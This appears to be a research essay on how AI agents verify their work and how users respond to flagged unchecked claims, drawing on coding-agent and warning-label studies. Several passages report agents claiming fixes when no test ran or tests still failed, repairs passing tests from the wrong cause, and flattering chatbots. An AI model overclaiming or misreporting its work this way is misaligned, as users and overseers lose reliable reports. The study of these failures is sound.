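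A probable reason is that the suites didn't cover the features most at risk. In the main runs, when an agent broke something, it was usually a feature from an earlier request in the same chain. The tests for that feature were hidden, so unless the agent had added a good test of its own, no test in the project's suite would fail.

Sometimes the check found the error and the agent didn't act on it. In at least 43 of the 300 missed errors in the sample, the agent's test output had included a test that later failed in the hidden check, and that test was still failing when the agent last mentioned it.

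Running one of the hidden checks took about 17 seconds and cost an estimated tenth of a cent. These figures exclude the work of writing the tests, which the projects' developers had already done. A new feature has no tests yet, and writing a test that reflects what the user wants may take longer than writing the feature.

A missed error did more harm as the work continued. Requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often, and agents completed only 51 percent of the chains. Completion rose to 59 percent when the researchers told the agents after each failed request that it had not passed verification and let them try one repair. For two of the models, naming the failing test once helped about as much as three rounds of saying only that verification had failed. A check that shows where the error is can therefore help considerably more than one that shows only that something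 is wrong.

False alarms did less damage here than with citations. When Cuadron and Gupta deliberately rejected one correct submission in ten, the completion rate fell by at most 2 percentage points. The agent looked at its code again and almost always left it working, and no person had to spend time on the alarm.

### A pass from the wrong cause

*When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) examines why individual repairs passed their tests. It covers 118 attempts by two fairly small models on 31 repair tasks from real projects. In 33 attempts, the agent edited the code, declared the job finished and passed both required tests, but several of these repairs were still wrong.

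One task involved Django, a toolkit for building websites. Programs often hold text briefly before displaying it, and a command called *flush* should make them display it immediately. In Django's output wrapper, this command did nothing. One model made the program flush after every write but left the flush command broken. The official test wrote some text, called flush, wrote more text, and then checked only whether any flush had happened. The repair passed because the writes had triggered a flush. It also caused crashes on outputs that accept text but have no flush command.

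The other model repaired the command correctly, but both repairs produced identical test results, so nobody could tell from them which repair was good. Gao distinguished the two by clearing the record after the first write and then calling flush alone.

In another attempt, the agent's edit broke code that the test program needed to start. Neither required test ran, so there was no test evidence about whether the repair worked, but the agent still claimed a fix.

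Gao also examined five cases in which agents had written scripts that imitated part of a project and then tested the imitation. The scripts passed with the agents' repairs, but also with the original faulty code. An agent can avoid this by running a new test on the old code first. If the test passes there, it can't detect the fault that the user wants repaired.

Existing tests can still be valuable, since two other faulty repairs passed the required tests but failed tests elsewhere in the same projects. So a full suite is probably worth running when it takes only a few minutes, even though Cuadron and Gupta found no association between running it and missing fewer errors. Gao's cases show how a faulty repair can pass, but not how often one does.

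An agent can also misunderstand a valid result. Gao gave two models records of 16 checks, some of them incomplete, and asked for a verdict and an account of what each check had established. All 122 verdicts that the models delivered were correct. But only 95 of the 128 responses Gao had requested got both the facts and the scope right. Sixteen misstated the facts, and another eleven claimed more than the record allowed. (The other six delivered no verdict.)

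### Why a model's review of its own work is weak evidence

A model can review its own work in seconds, without a test. Yin argues that the result can't serve as an objective reference, even if a second model does the review. The second model is external to the first but not independent of it, because language models make errors in similar ways. Running the code or taking a measurement avoids this problem because the result doesn't come from a language model.

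Independence matters most when an agent combines checks. Suppose 10 percent of repairs are faulty and two checks each catch 80 percent of the faults. If the checks miss faults independently, 0.4 percent of repairs are faulty and pass both. If they miss exactly the same faults, the second check adds nothing, and 2 percent are faulty and pass both. Asking one model to review its work three times may be close to the second case.

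Yin's argument is conceptual, but experiments give it some support. Samani and Atkeson discuss a study by Valmeekam and colleagues in which GPT-4, now an old model, planned how to rearrange blocks and then judged its own plans. It caught 7 of the 45 invalid plans, about 16 percent, and wrongly rejected one of the 55 valid ones. A conventional program that applied the puzzle's rules was much more useful. When GPT-4 revised its plans using that program's feedback, the number of valid plans rose from 40 to 88 out of 100.

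Cuadron and Gupta found that current models, though far more capable, also review code poorly. Each of ten models judged 2,180 pieces of finished work, half of them wrong, without knowing which model had written them. On average they were right 53 percent of the time. Seven models accepted 77 to 95 percent of the wrong work, and the other three rejected 41 to 58 percent of the correct work.

These cases were difficult because an agent had already submitted the wrong versions as finished. A model may be better at catching slips in a first draft. A reviewing agent can also gather new evidence, for example by running the code on an invoice that the first agent never tried. Most of the review's value then comes from the new run, so the report should mention that run rather than saying that "a second agent reviewed the work".

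Human reviewers aren't fully independent either if they rely on the agent's summary. A colleague who reads the mistaken claim "discounts apply after tax" in the report may accept it and go on to check the arithmetic. She is more likely to notice the mistake if she starts from the user's original request.

### What a check counts for

A check should count toward an agent's duty of inquiry only for errors it could have revealed. A surveyor who looks at a house from the street, for example, has inspected it but learned nothing about what supports the chimneys. The flush test would have given the same result even if the claim had been false. An agent can look for this problem before it runs a check.

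The number of checks is a poor measure of how careful an agent has been. Fifty tests on sterling invoices give no evidence that the code converts euros correctly. The detection rate in the cost model should therefore be the rate for the errors that matter for the job. If a company has just started billing in euros, and a test catches 80 percent of faults in general but none in currency conversion, the agent should use a detection rate of zero for conversion errors.

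After a partial check, the agent should still tell the user what it did not check. It can't list everything, because the list is endless, but it should name a gap if the user would probably assume the check covered it and an error there would change what she does. For example, the agent could write: "The totals were right on twenty sterling invoices. I have not tested invoices in other currencies, which go through the same code." For a citation, it could write: "The reference matches the publisher's record. I have not read the paper to see whether it supports this sentence."

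The conditions of a test can matter as much as the cases it covers. In one of Gao's examples, a data-compression library allocated no extra memory when tested after a warm-up run, but it did allocate some on its first run. A user who cares about the first run needs to know about the warm-up.

The agent still has a duty of care for whatever it hasn't checked, so if testing a euro invoice would take one more minute, it should test the invoice rather than flag it as unverified.

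Sometimes the missing evidence can't change the decision. Yin applied a scoring rule for suspected appendicitis to fictional patients with incomplete records. The program calculated the lowest and highest possible scores instead of guessing the missing values. One patient could have scored anywhere from 3 to 8, which was too wide a range to support a diagnosis. Another could have scored from 7 to 9, which meant high risk whatever the missing result was. An agent can reason the same way about untested invoices. If the company will hold back all its foreign invoices until next month anyway, tonight's report hardly needs a flag about them.

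### Requirements with no affordable check

Some claims can be checked only partially, however much effort the agent makes. Yin distinguishes between showing that the proposed answers are right and showing that none is missing. In one experiment, a model gave only 2 as the solution to a problem whose solutions were 0 and 2. Substituting 2 into the problem confirmed that it worked but couldn't reveal that 0 was missing. Solving the equation for all its solutions revealed the omission.

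That remedy is available because the problem is formal. Yin argues that claims about the open world have no such remedy. Suppose the agent wants to report that no other supplier uses the old file format. It can search the company's records and find none, but the search would miss any supplier that isn't in them. The agent can instead make the narrower claim that it found no other supplier in the records, and name the records it searched.

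Other requirements concern the future, such as whether the code will still work after the supplier's next update. Some are matters of judgement, such as whether customers will find the new invoice easier to read. The company could survey a few hundred customers, but it probably wouldn't pay for that before changing a font. Some actions can't be rehearsed realistically. Sending an email with an attachment to a test account won't show how four thousand customers' mail systems will treat it.

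An agent may be right to skip a check that would take too much time, effort or money. But the claim is no better supported than if the agent had skipped an easy check. The agent still needs to tell the user that the claim is unverified and what checking it would take.

The agent may also be able to reduce the stakes. It could send ten invoices, wait an hour for complaints or returned emails, and then send the rest. This gives it evidence that no test could provide, while at most ten customers receive a faulty invoice. Sending a small batch first gives little protection if an error would be permanent or stay hidden for months. In those cases, the agent must either flag the risk to someone who can accept it or withhold the action.

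### Hundreds of small checks

Checks that take seconds can add up. If an agent writes a market report with 300 factual claims and looks up each one, the lookups take about 45 minutes and cost less than $2. This assumes about nine seconds and half a cent per lookup, roughly what Kim and colleagues recorded for GPT-5.1 with database searches. The agent can shorten the wait by running many lookups at once.

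Lookup errors add up over a long report. Suppose a report makes 300 claims and 2 percent of them are wrong. If the lookup catches 80 percent of wrong claims and raises false alarms on 5 percent of true ones, it will catch about five of the six wrong claims and raise about fifteen false alarms that somebody has to resolve. If the errors are independent, there is still about a 70 percent chance that the finished report contains at least one wrong claim. The agent can truthfully write that it looked up every claim, but it shouldn't write that every claim is correct.

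Small risks also added up in Cuadron and Gupta's chains. The chance of a first failure was only a few percent at each request, but only 39 percent of attempts got through twenty requests without a missed error or a broken feature. They advise users to check a piece of work before building on it. For the market report, the agent should first check the figures that its other calculations depend on. A wrong exchange rate could make forty claims wrong, and one lookup would prevent that.

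The agent can also check a random sample. If it checks 60 of the 300 claims and finds no errors, it has good evidence that the report is mostly accurate. If 15 claims were wrong, a sample of that size would miss all of them only about 3 percent of the time. But if 5 were wrong, it would miss all of them about a third of the time. So, as with the lawyers' sample of contracts, a figure that someone will use to set a price still needs its own check.

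## What readers do with a flag

In the cost model, a novice runs her own check after 30 percent of flags and an expert after 90 percent. Both figures are guesses, and the choice between checking a claim and flagging it can depend on them.

Suppose the agent writes to the office manager, "The supplier's guide from last year lists the old format. I have not asked whether that still holds." Before the flag can prevent a loss, she has to notice it, understand that it concerns the file format and not the invoice totals, and believe that the format is in doubt. She can then ring the supplier, hold the file back or send it anyway. If 80 percent of readers notice the flag, 80 percent of those understand it, 80 percent of those believe it, and 60 percent of those who believe it go on to check, about 31 percent of all readers check. For 90 percent to check, about 97 percent of the readers who reach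 each step would have to complete it.

Most experiments measure only whether people end up relying on an answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on what people do when a company's chatbot may be wrong. It distinguishes doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. All 18 studies in its table examine reliance, but only six examine checking and two examine doubt. When a warning fails, researchers therefore often can't tell whether people overlooked it, disbelieved it or ignored it.

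These experiments also tested messages about how confident or fallible an AI system is, so the results apply to flags only indirectly.

### Noticing and understanding

A reader may miss a flag because she isn't looking for one. Blanchard and colleagues cite research showing that people seldom stop to judge whether a cooperative speaker is telling the truth unless something prompts them. The office manager is reading the report to find out whether she can send the invoices, so she may not notice a sentence near the end about last year's guide.

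There is little good evidence on where to put a warning. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, surveyed 52 people and found that a disclaimer's position made no significant difference to how much they said it influenced them. But they rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 even for texts that had no disclaimer, close to the 3.26 they gave for texts with a banner at the top, so we can learn very little from their answers.

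A reader who notices a warning may still misunderstand what it covers. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) had 192 people answer eight hard medical questions with help from a language model that was right about four of them. All the participants had degrees, and none worked in medicine. One group saw only the model's answers. The others also saw its uncertainty, shown as a single score for the whole answer, as a score for each step in a diagram of its argument, or as red shading on individual words.

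The word-by-word shading raised people's agreement with the model to 73 percent of questions, compared with 67 percent for the group that saw only answers. The increase was about 6 percentage points whether the model was right or wrong. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that word-by-word cues reassure readers, perhaps because most of the words look safe. Some participants used the shading to decide what to check, while others called it "visual noise".

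Readers can also easily misread shading, which shows the probability the model gave each word. A word can have low probability because another word would have worked as well. The model can also give high probability to the words of a false statement.

A written flag avoids this problem if it names the claim. At the end of a report on three edits, "I have not tested this" could refer to the last edit or to all of them. "I have not run the code since I changed the totals" is clear.

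### Believing the warning

People can accept that AI systems make mistakes and still trust the answer in front of them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter and agree with them. Each person saw either no label, a label identifying the chatbot as an AI, a warning that it was sycophantic, or a warning that also described the effect this could have.

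The basic label made no significant difference to what people thought of the chatbot. The stronger labels made it seem less objective, and the strongest lowered ratings of its answers by 0.14 standard deviations, a small effect. Even so, the labels had little effect on how much people followed its advice.

Blanchard and colleagues describe a similar result from a 2025 experiment by Spearing and colleagues. Discrediting AI as a source in advance made people trust it less in general but didn't significantly reduce the influence of particular pieces of AI-generated misinformation.

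More specific warnings can have the same problem. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser tool for two weeks. The tool used a second language model to check each reply for problems such as overconfidence, invented facts or false claims of verification, then highlighted any problem passages and offered an explanation. Nearly all the users said they were more aware of AI's possible harms, but this didn't necessarily change their behaviour discernibly. With only 45 people, the study could easily have missed a modest change.

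A warning can even increase trust. One of Todkar's participants felt more confident because the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations. This is only one person's remark, but a user could react to an agent's flag the same way. The office manager might assume that an agent careful enough to mention the supplier would have contacted them if it mattered. The agent can make this less likely by saying why it didn't contact the supplier.

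Readers also judge warnings by experience. Some participants in the medical experiment noticed that the model's stated certainty didn't always match the quality of its answers, and they became less willing to rely on it. An agent's flags could lose credibility in the same way if it often marked claims as unverified after checking them.

### Checking, discounting or carrying on

In 2024, Sunnie Kim, Vera Liao and colleagues tested whether people would be more careful if an AI search engine expressed doubt. Participants used it to answer medical questions, and some of its answers were wrong. According to Villavicencio and colleagues' summary, participants relied less on wrong answers when the search engine said "I'm not sure, but...", and an impersonal statement of uncertainty was less effective.

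But Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne point out in *The Decision to Verify* (2026) that participants with access to the AI looked things up less and did worse than those without it. They also criticise the 2024 experiment for relying on people's own reports of whether they had searched.

Later experiments recorded what people did. In the medical experiment, participants could open links supplied by the model or search the web. Those who saw only the answers opened links on 56 percent of questions and searched on 34 percent. Those who saw the diagram with a score for each step opened links on 32 percent and searched on 25 percent. Neither the single score nor the shaded words significantly changed either rate. Accuracy ranged from 62 to 66 percent across the groups and did not differ significantly.

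Villavicencio and colleagues think people treated the diagram as a substitute for outside evidence. One participant who saw it didn't verify anything because the AI seemed to have summarised all the key information.

On a more favourable reading, the diagram may mainly have spared people unnecessary searches. People who saw it searched on 34 percent of the questions the model got wrong but only 16 percent of those it got right, while the answers-only group searched on 34 percent overall. This reading is tentative because accuracy didn't improve and the paper's figures for opening links are inconsistent.

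Whether someone checks may depend more on the person than on the answer. Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was right about half of them. A browser extension recorded which web pages they visited. Not counting AI tools, 82 people opened web pages for all six questions, 63 for none and 54 for some. Participants were no more likely to open a page when the chatbot was wrong. People who generally trusted chatbots checked less.

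When asked afterwards how they had decided whether to check, 115 of the 199 participants said they checked only under certain conditions. That is about twice the 54 who opened ordinary web pages for some questions but not others, although some of the 115 may have checked with another AI tool. All participants were willing to install a tracking extension, so the split may be different among other users.

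No flag appeared in this experiment, so it can't show how many people a flag would persuade to check. But it suggests that an average can hide differences between users. If users check 30 percent of flags overall, it could be that every user checks three flags in ten, or that three users in ten check every flag and the rest check none. An agent that works for one person for months should find out how often that person checks its flags.

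Half the participants used a version of the chatbot that called each question amazing and added emojis. This warm tone roughly doubled the odds that they would agree with a wrong answer, although the estimate is imprecise. It had no significant effect on whether they checked.

Checking didn't always help, either. People who opened a larger number of ordinary web pages weren't significantly more accurate. Yazan and colleagues had taken the chatbot's wrong answers from common but misleading search results, so a search could easily seem to confirm them. The cost model uses a figure of 80 percent for the share of errors a user's own check catches, which is too high if the user looks in the same unreliable places as the agent.

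A reader can also discount a claim without checking it. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 online workers two difficult reasoning questions from the American law-school admission test and asked them to estimate the number of beans or sweets in two jars. Participants answered each question, saw advice from GPT-4o that might be good or bad, and answered again. For one group, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it. The researchers asked participants not to use outside sources, so participants could act on the reminder only by thinking harder about the question.

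On the law-school questions, people who saw the reminder rejected wrong advice 56 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for those who saw plain advice. The reminder didn't make people more reluctant to accept correct advice. Bo and colleagues measured how well people told correct advice from wrong advice by dividing people's acceptance rate for correct advice by their acceptance rate for wrong advice. The reminder raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04).

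This was the only significant result among twelve comparisons of that ratio, so it may be luck. The reminder didn't significantly improve the ratio for the jars. Still, the significant result suggests that a warning may help even if nobody runs a check.

Making people work harder had a clearer drawback. Another group saw the model's reasoning about the jars but not its final number. Any move toward the model's estimate counted as following its advice. This group resisted bad advice 43 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for people who saw the number, but followed good advice only 67 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent. They also spent much longer on the advice. If an agent makes the user work out what it found, the user may miss useful information in the same way.

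### Disclaimers, hedges and specific flags

Evidence is mixed on standing disclaimers, which are the same for every answer. Blanchard and colleagues describe a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues in which the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" didn't change how far medical students followed its diagnostic advice. But Bo and colleagues cite a classroom study in which a disclaimer made students rely less on wrong guidance, and their own reminder helped with the law-school questions. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the methods they reviewed. That seems fair, although a disclaimer takes so little effort that even a small benefit could justify it.

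More specific information looks more promising. In a 2023 study by Cabrera and colleagues, which the review also covers, descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail helped people detect its errors and rely on it more appropriately in three kinds of task. Blanchard and colleagues also report that explicit statements that no source data exist have changed people's behaviour. Such a statement is close to a flag, because the reader learns from it what evidence is missing.

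Making a claim easier to check may also help. In another experiment from the review, source citations reduced reliance on wrong answers, while explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source makes checking easier, whereas an explanation can make an answer feel complete. If so, an agent should keep the reasoning in a flag short and tell the reader where to check the claim.

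The table applies this evidence to the invoicing job.

| Message | Example | What the office manager learns | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing disclaimer | "AI can make mistakes. Check important information." | Nothing about the file format in particular | No effect on medical students; some benefit on one task in the experiment by Bo and colleagues |
| General hedge | "I'm not sure, but the supplier probably still accepts the old format." | The agent has doubts, but she doesn't know why | First-person doubt reduced reliance on wrong answers in 2024 |
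| Specific flag | "The supplier's guide from last year lists the old format. I have not asked whether that still holds. Their accounts desk can tell you." | Which claim is unchecked, what it rests on and whom to ask | Benefits from descriptions of likely failures and from source citations, but no direct test |

The specific flag should work best because it addresses several of the failures described above: it names the claim, gives the reader a reason to doubt it and makes the check easier. This is still a prediction, because none of these experiments compared all three messages while recording whether people checked.

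### When everything has a flag

Flags become less useful as an agent writes more of them, even if the reader pays perfect attention. Suppose a report contains 40 claims, four of them wrong, and the reader has time to check eight, with each check having an 80 percent chance of catching an error if there is one. If the agent flags eight claims, including three of the wrong ones, the reader checks those eight and finds 2.4 errors on average. If the agent flags all 40, the reader has to choose eight at random and finds only 0.64 on average.

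Repeated flags may also make a reader pay less attention, an effect psychologists call *habituation*. The direct evidence comes from computer security, where people see the same kinds of warning repeatedly. Elangovan and colleagues cite security studies in which repeated or poorly explained warnings lost people's attention. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on exposing manipulation by chatbots, cites *From Warning to Wallpaper*, a 2016 article by Anderson and colleagues on why the brain habituates to security warnings. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study that followed habituation over time with brain scans, eye tracking and field experiments.

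Readers may keep noticing an agent's flags for longer than they notice security warnings, many of which look alike and interrupt what someone is doing. A flag about a supplier's file format, for example, is part of a report the user has chosen to read, and its wording changes with the job. But it is also easier to skim past than a box that blocks the screen.

Habituation to AI warnings is still mostly a hypothesis. Todkar attributes the weakness of disclaimers partly to habituation, but a single short survey can't show attention fading over time. Bo and colleagues also expect a fixed disclaimer to lose its effect, but their participants saw it only four times. They suggest that it may work best for new or occasional users, and propose varying the wording or showing a warning only when errors are likely.

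An agent can use fewer flags by checking more claims, leaving out those the user doesn't need, or covering several with one flag. It can't honestly leave unchecked claims unflagged. For example, it could write, "I took all 40 prices from last year's catalogue and have not checked any of them. The exchange rate matters most, because 25 of the prices depend on it." The reader then has one warning to read and knows what to check first.

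### What uptake figure to use

Uptake is the extra checking that a flag causes, so measuring it requires a comparison with people who saw no flag. In the medical experiment, the single score and the shaded words had no clear effect on checking. The diagram reduced it by about 10 percentage points for web searches and 24 for links. These displays showed confidence, so a specific flag might have much higher uptake, but an agent's developer shouldn't assume that every statement of uncertainty will lead to more checking.

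Uptake also leaves out the benefit of discounting. On the law-school questions, the reminder reduced acceptance of wrong advice from 56 to 44 percent, or by about a fifth. If a flag had the same effect on the office manager, it would prevent about a fifth of the losses without any check, compared with the 24 percent prevented by an uptake of 30 percent in the cost model. But the model would also have to include the cost of holding back files that were fine.

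For the repair, the one-minute test is better than a flag at any uptake, so the uncertainty about uptake doesn't matter. For the supplier's file format, the table uses the cost model's other figures to show how large the loss from a rejected file must be to make asking the supplier better than flagging the claim.

| Uptake | Ask the supplier if a rejected file would cost more than |
|---|---|
| 0% | £3,100 |
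| 30% | £4,100 |
| 50% | £5,300 |
| 90% | £12,200 |

For a novice, the threshold changes fairly little as uptake rises from zero to 30 percent, so a developer can assume a low figure without much risk. But raising uptake from 50 to 90 percent for an expert more than doubles the threshold. An agent that assumes 90 percent when actual uptake is 50 percent will leave many serious errors for someone else to find.

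We learn least about experts from these experiments. Villavicencio and colleagues excluded anyone with a medical job from their medical questions. Bo and colleagues paid a bonus of at most 26 cents for correct answers, and Yazan and colleagues paid 10 pence per question. The review includes a field experiment with management consultants, but that experiment tested training in how to use AI. None of these studies measured how often an accountant checks a flagged total before sending four thousand invoices, or whether she still does so after six months of flags.

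Professionals might check more because they would have to answer for the mistake, or less because they are busy and the agent has usually been right. A company could find out by giving some staff specific flags and others general ones, then logging who runs the suggested check. It would also need to log checks of unflagged claims, in case those become rarer.

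## When the user is better placed to check

The office manager can call the supplier's accounts desk about the file format and get an answer in ten minutes. The agent has no phone and would have to write and wait two days, so it makes sense to leave this check to her, though much less sense to leave her the one-minute test of the invoicing code.

### Four conditions

An agent can reasonably pass a check to the user if:

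1. she can reach evidence that the agent can't, such as a person, a locked system or a physical object
2. she can tell from the result whether the claim is true
3. she has time to do the check before anyone acts on the claim
4. the check costs her about as much as it would cost the agent, or less.

The second and third conditions must be met, because a check prevents no losses if the user can't interpret it or finish it in time. The first and fourth are reasons for her to do the check instead of the agent. If the agent can't do the check at all, there is no need to compare its effort with hers, and the check only has to be worth her time.

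The table applies the conditions to a developer and a layperson who receive untested code, a pharmacist and a patient who receive a dose an agent calculated, and a manager whose agent can't phone the supplier.

| Person and claim | What she has that the agent lacks | Can she judge the result? | Time and cost | Who should check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, untested code | Perhaps a password to the live system | Yes | Minutes, if she is at her desk | The agent, except for tests that need the live system |
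| Office manager, untested code | Knowledge of what customers should pay | She can judge a total but not the code | Minutes, if the agent prepares drafts | The agent, and then she looks at a few invoices |
| Pharmacist, a dose | The patient's records and the prescriber's number | Yes | Minutes, before she hands over the medicine | The pharmacist |
| Patient, a dose | Knowledge of what else she takes | No | She may take the tablet tonight | The pharmacist or the prescriber |
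| Office manager, the file format | A contact at the supplier | Yes | Ten minutes, against two days for the agent | The office manager |

The office manager can't read code, so asking her to "review the changes" won't help. But if the agent prepares five draft invoices for regular customers, she can probably spot a wrong total in a couple of minutes. She might also catch an error that the agent's own tests would miss, such as a discount that the code applies after tax instead of before.

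The patient can't tell whether the dose is too high, so "please verify this dose" protects her little more than stating the dose as fact. But she may take a medicine that isn't in the pharmacist's records, so the agent should ask her about that and leave the dose to the pharmacist. If she can't reach a pharmacist tonight, the agent should withhold the figure and tell her whom to call.

The office manager meets all four conditions for checking the supplier's format only if the agent asks early enough. If the agent first mentions the format at six o'clock on the evening the file is due, the accounts desk will already be closed. An agent that will need someone else to check a claim should ask at the start of the job and do its other work while it waits.

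### How much expertise helps

Experts catch more errors than novices, but they still miss many. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. The system was simulated and its suggestions weren't written by a language model, so the exact figures may not apply to agents.

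More recent results are no more reassuring. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. They caught 44 percent of the planted errors and objected to 10 percent of the correct assessments. They changed their own ratings about as often after a correct assessment (17 percent) as after a planted error (21 percent), so their doubts had little visible effect on how they used the advice. The experts relied on judgement rather than tests, but they caught far fewer errors than the 80 percent that the cost model assumes for the user's own check. At 44 percent, flagging a £2,000 risk to an expert costs £140 on average instead of £75.

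Experts may not check the part of an answer that is wrong. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes ten specialists who tested a system that answers questions about research papers. When the system gave full citations, only one of the ten set out to check them. The others found wrong citations by accident, if at all. Experts may also be in a hurry. According to earlier research cited in *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026), developers tend to avoid the effort of understanding code when their priority is to finish the task.

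*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who build software by describing what they want to an AI tool. A third were professional developers, a third novices and a third people with no training. All three groups had similar views of the code's strengths and weaknesses, but about 45 percent of the professionals said they always check it before use, and only the untrained group included people who said they never do. Less experienced people also relied more on asking the tool to try again than on finding the fault themselves. Untrained users therefore already know, without seeing a flag, that the code may be wrong, and they need a way to find out whether it is.

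These accounts are self-reported, and another survey found less difference. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), researchers who write programs reported evaluating AI code in much the same ways whatever their experience, most often by just running it. But those with less than about four years' experience trusted the AI more than themselves, while more experienced researchers trusted themselves more. Two people can learn different things from running the same program, so an agent can't infer much about a user's expertise from the fact that she ran the code.

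Telling novices to distrust everything would be a mistake. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's suggested diagnoses helped less experienced doctors but made no difference to specialists, although biased suggestions removed much of the benefit. Novices can benefit more from right answers but also be harmed more by wrong ones, so helping them tell the two apart is especially valuable.

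### Answers that are easier to judge

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, call this property *error verifiability*, the extent to which an answer's explanation helps a reader judge correctly whether the answer is right. Their measure gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, and to answers that are easy and hard to judge without an explanation. Without this weighting, a reader who accepted everything from a model that is right 90 percent of the time would score 90 percent. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

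In a small experiment, 19 students judged answers to competition maths problems. They were right 84 percent of the time when they saw only the answer and 81 percent when they also saw the model's explanation. Most of the other results come from language models that stood in for human readers. These models' judgements agreed only moderately with the students', so we should treat those results with some caution.

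Of the seven models, the most accurate tended to have some of the lowest scores for verifiability. Training made two small models much more accurate but didn't make their errors easier to spot. For one of them, training on people's preferences lowered the verifiability score from 0.72 to 0.60 on the wrong answers that were hardest to spot, perhaps because its explanations had become more fluent.

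Zhu and colleagues then rewrote the explanations without changing the answers. Numbered steps, formal wording and simpler language all made errors harder to spot in primary-school maths and had mixed effects elsewhere. Making the least confident answers sound unsure hardly helped, because the models' confidence was often a poor indicator of whether they were wrong.

Two rewrites did help. For maths, a model compared the explanation with other attempts at the same problem and marked where they disagreed, which raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08. This didn't reliably help with factual questions. For those, a stronger model checked each claim and marked the ones it judged wrong or couldn't verify, which raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09.

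The rewrites that worked added information from outside the original explanation, while those that failed only changed how it read. To help the user check, an agent should therefore look for evidence rather than polish the explanation. The experiment was artificial in that it left wrong answers in place to see whether readers would notice them, whereas an agent that finds an error should correct it.

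Explanations sometimes help. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that they were the most effective help on questions from the American law-school admission test. People who saw them agreed with 89 percent of the AI's correct answers but overcame only 47.5 percent of its wrong ones. Such questions contain everything a reader needs to test the reasoning, which is seldom true of a claim about a supplier.

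### Testing a claim with a few small checks

A user may be able to check parts of a piece of work but not the whole. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out when checking parts is enough. It uses the idea of an *interactive proof* from computer science, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover and decides from a series of checks whether to believe it.

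In one example, a language model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists everything that must hold, such as that no speaker is in two rooms at once. She picks one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If any check fails, she rejects the schedule. If exactly one of 100 requirements fails, each check has a 1 percent chance of finding it, however persuasive the model is. She decides beforehand how much risk of accepting a bad schedule she can tolerate, and keeps drawing until enough checks have passed to bring the risk below that level. If she runs out of time first, she doesn't accept the schedule, though she hasn't shown that it is wrong.

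For this to work:

- each check must have a known chance of exposing an error, whatever the model says
- the person must be able to carry out each check reliably
- the model must supply usable evidence when the claim is true
- enough checks must fit into the time she has.

More checks by the user aren't always better. Each one lowers the risk of accepting a false claim but gives her another chance to reject a true one by mistake.

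Suppose a fault in the invoicing code makes one total in ten wrong. If the office manager picks invoices at random and recalculates the totals, she needs 29 checks to bring the risk of seeing no error below 5 percent. If she overlooks one in ten of the wrong totals she checks, she needs 32. This assumes that she picks the invoices herself, since the agent might choose the easy ones, even without meaning to mislead her.

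Small random checks work badly for rare errors. For the schedule with 100 requirements, Zhang and colleagues calculate that an organiser who gets 90 percent of checks right needs more than 300 random checks to reduce the risk of missing an error to 5 percent. Going through the whole list twice would take 200 checks and leave a risk of about 1 percent, if her mistakes the second time are unrelated to those the first time.

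Some checks are better at exposing a single error. To test whether two large tables of numbers were multiplied correctly, a person can apply a short calculation with random numbers to the original tables and to the claimed product, then compare the results. A wrong product passes this check at most half the time. In an example with assumed error rates, five such checks keep the risk of accepting a wrong product below 3.3 percent, while redoing the whole multiplication carries a risk of up to 6.2 percent because people are prone to mistakes in long calculations. If the long calculation were half as demanding, it would also meet the example's 5 percent target. Greater expertise can have the same effect, so short checks may help novices most.

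Nobody has tested this method on people. The paper's simulations used a second language model as the verifier and let it ask any question instead of prescribing checks. On very hard exam questions, one verifier accepted 32 percent of the wrong first answers unchanged and 25 percent of the right ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the verifier may have lacked the knowledge or tools to check the difficult claims. A user who questions an agent at length about something she doesn't understand may do no better.

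### More checks than anyone can do

People already check some kinds of information more than others. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users, mostly young people in technical subjects. Two thirds agreed that they double-check information before acting on it. When asked what they always verify, 68 percent chose facts, 52 percent numbers and 37 percent creative ideas. The survey found no detectable connection between how much people trusted chatbots and how much they said they checked, and some described checking as a habit. In the browsing records that Yazan and colleagues collected, however, people who trusted chatbots checked less. People may overestimate how often they check.

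People may also fall out of the habit of checking when work arrives faster. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 *pull requests* at a software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Pull requests are proposed changes to a program that colleagues usually review before accepting. By April 2026 the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

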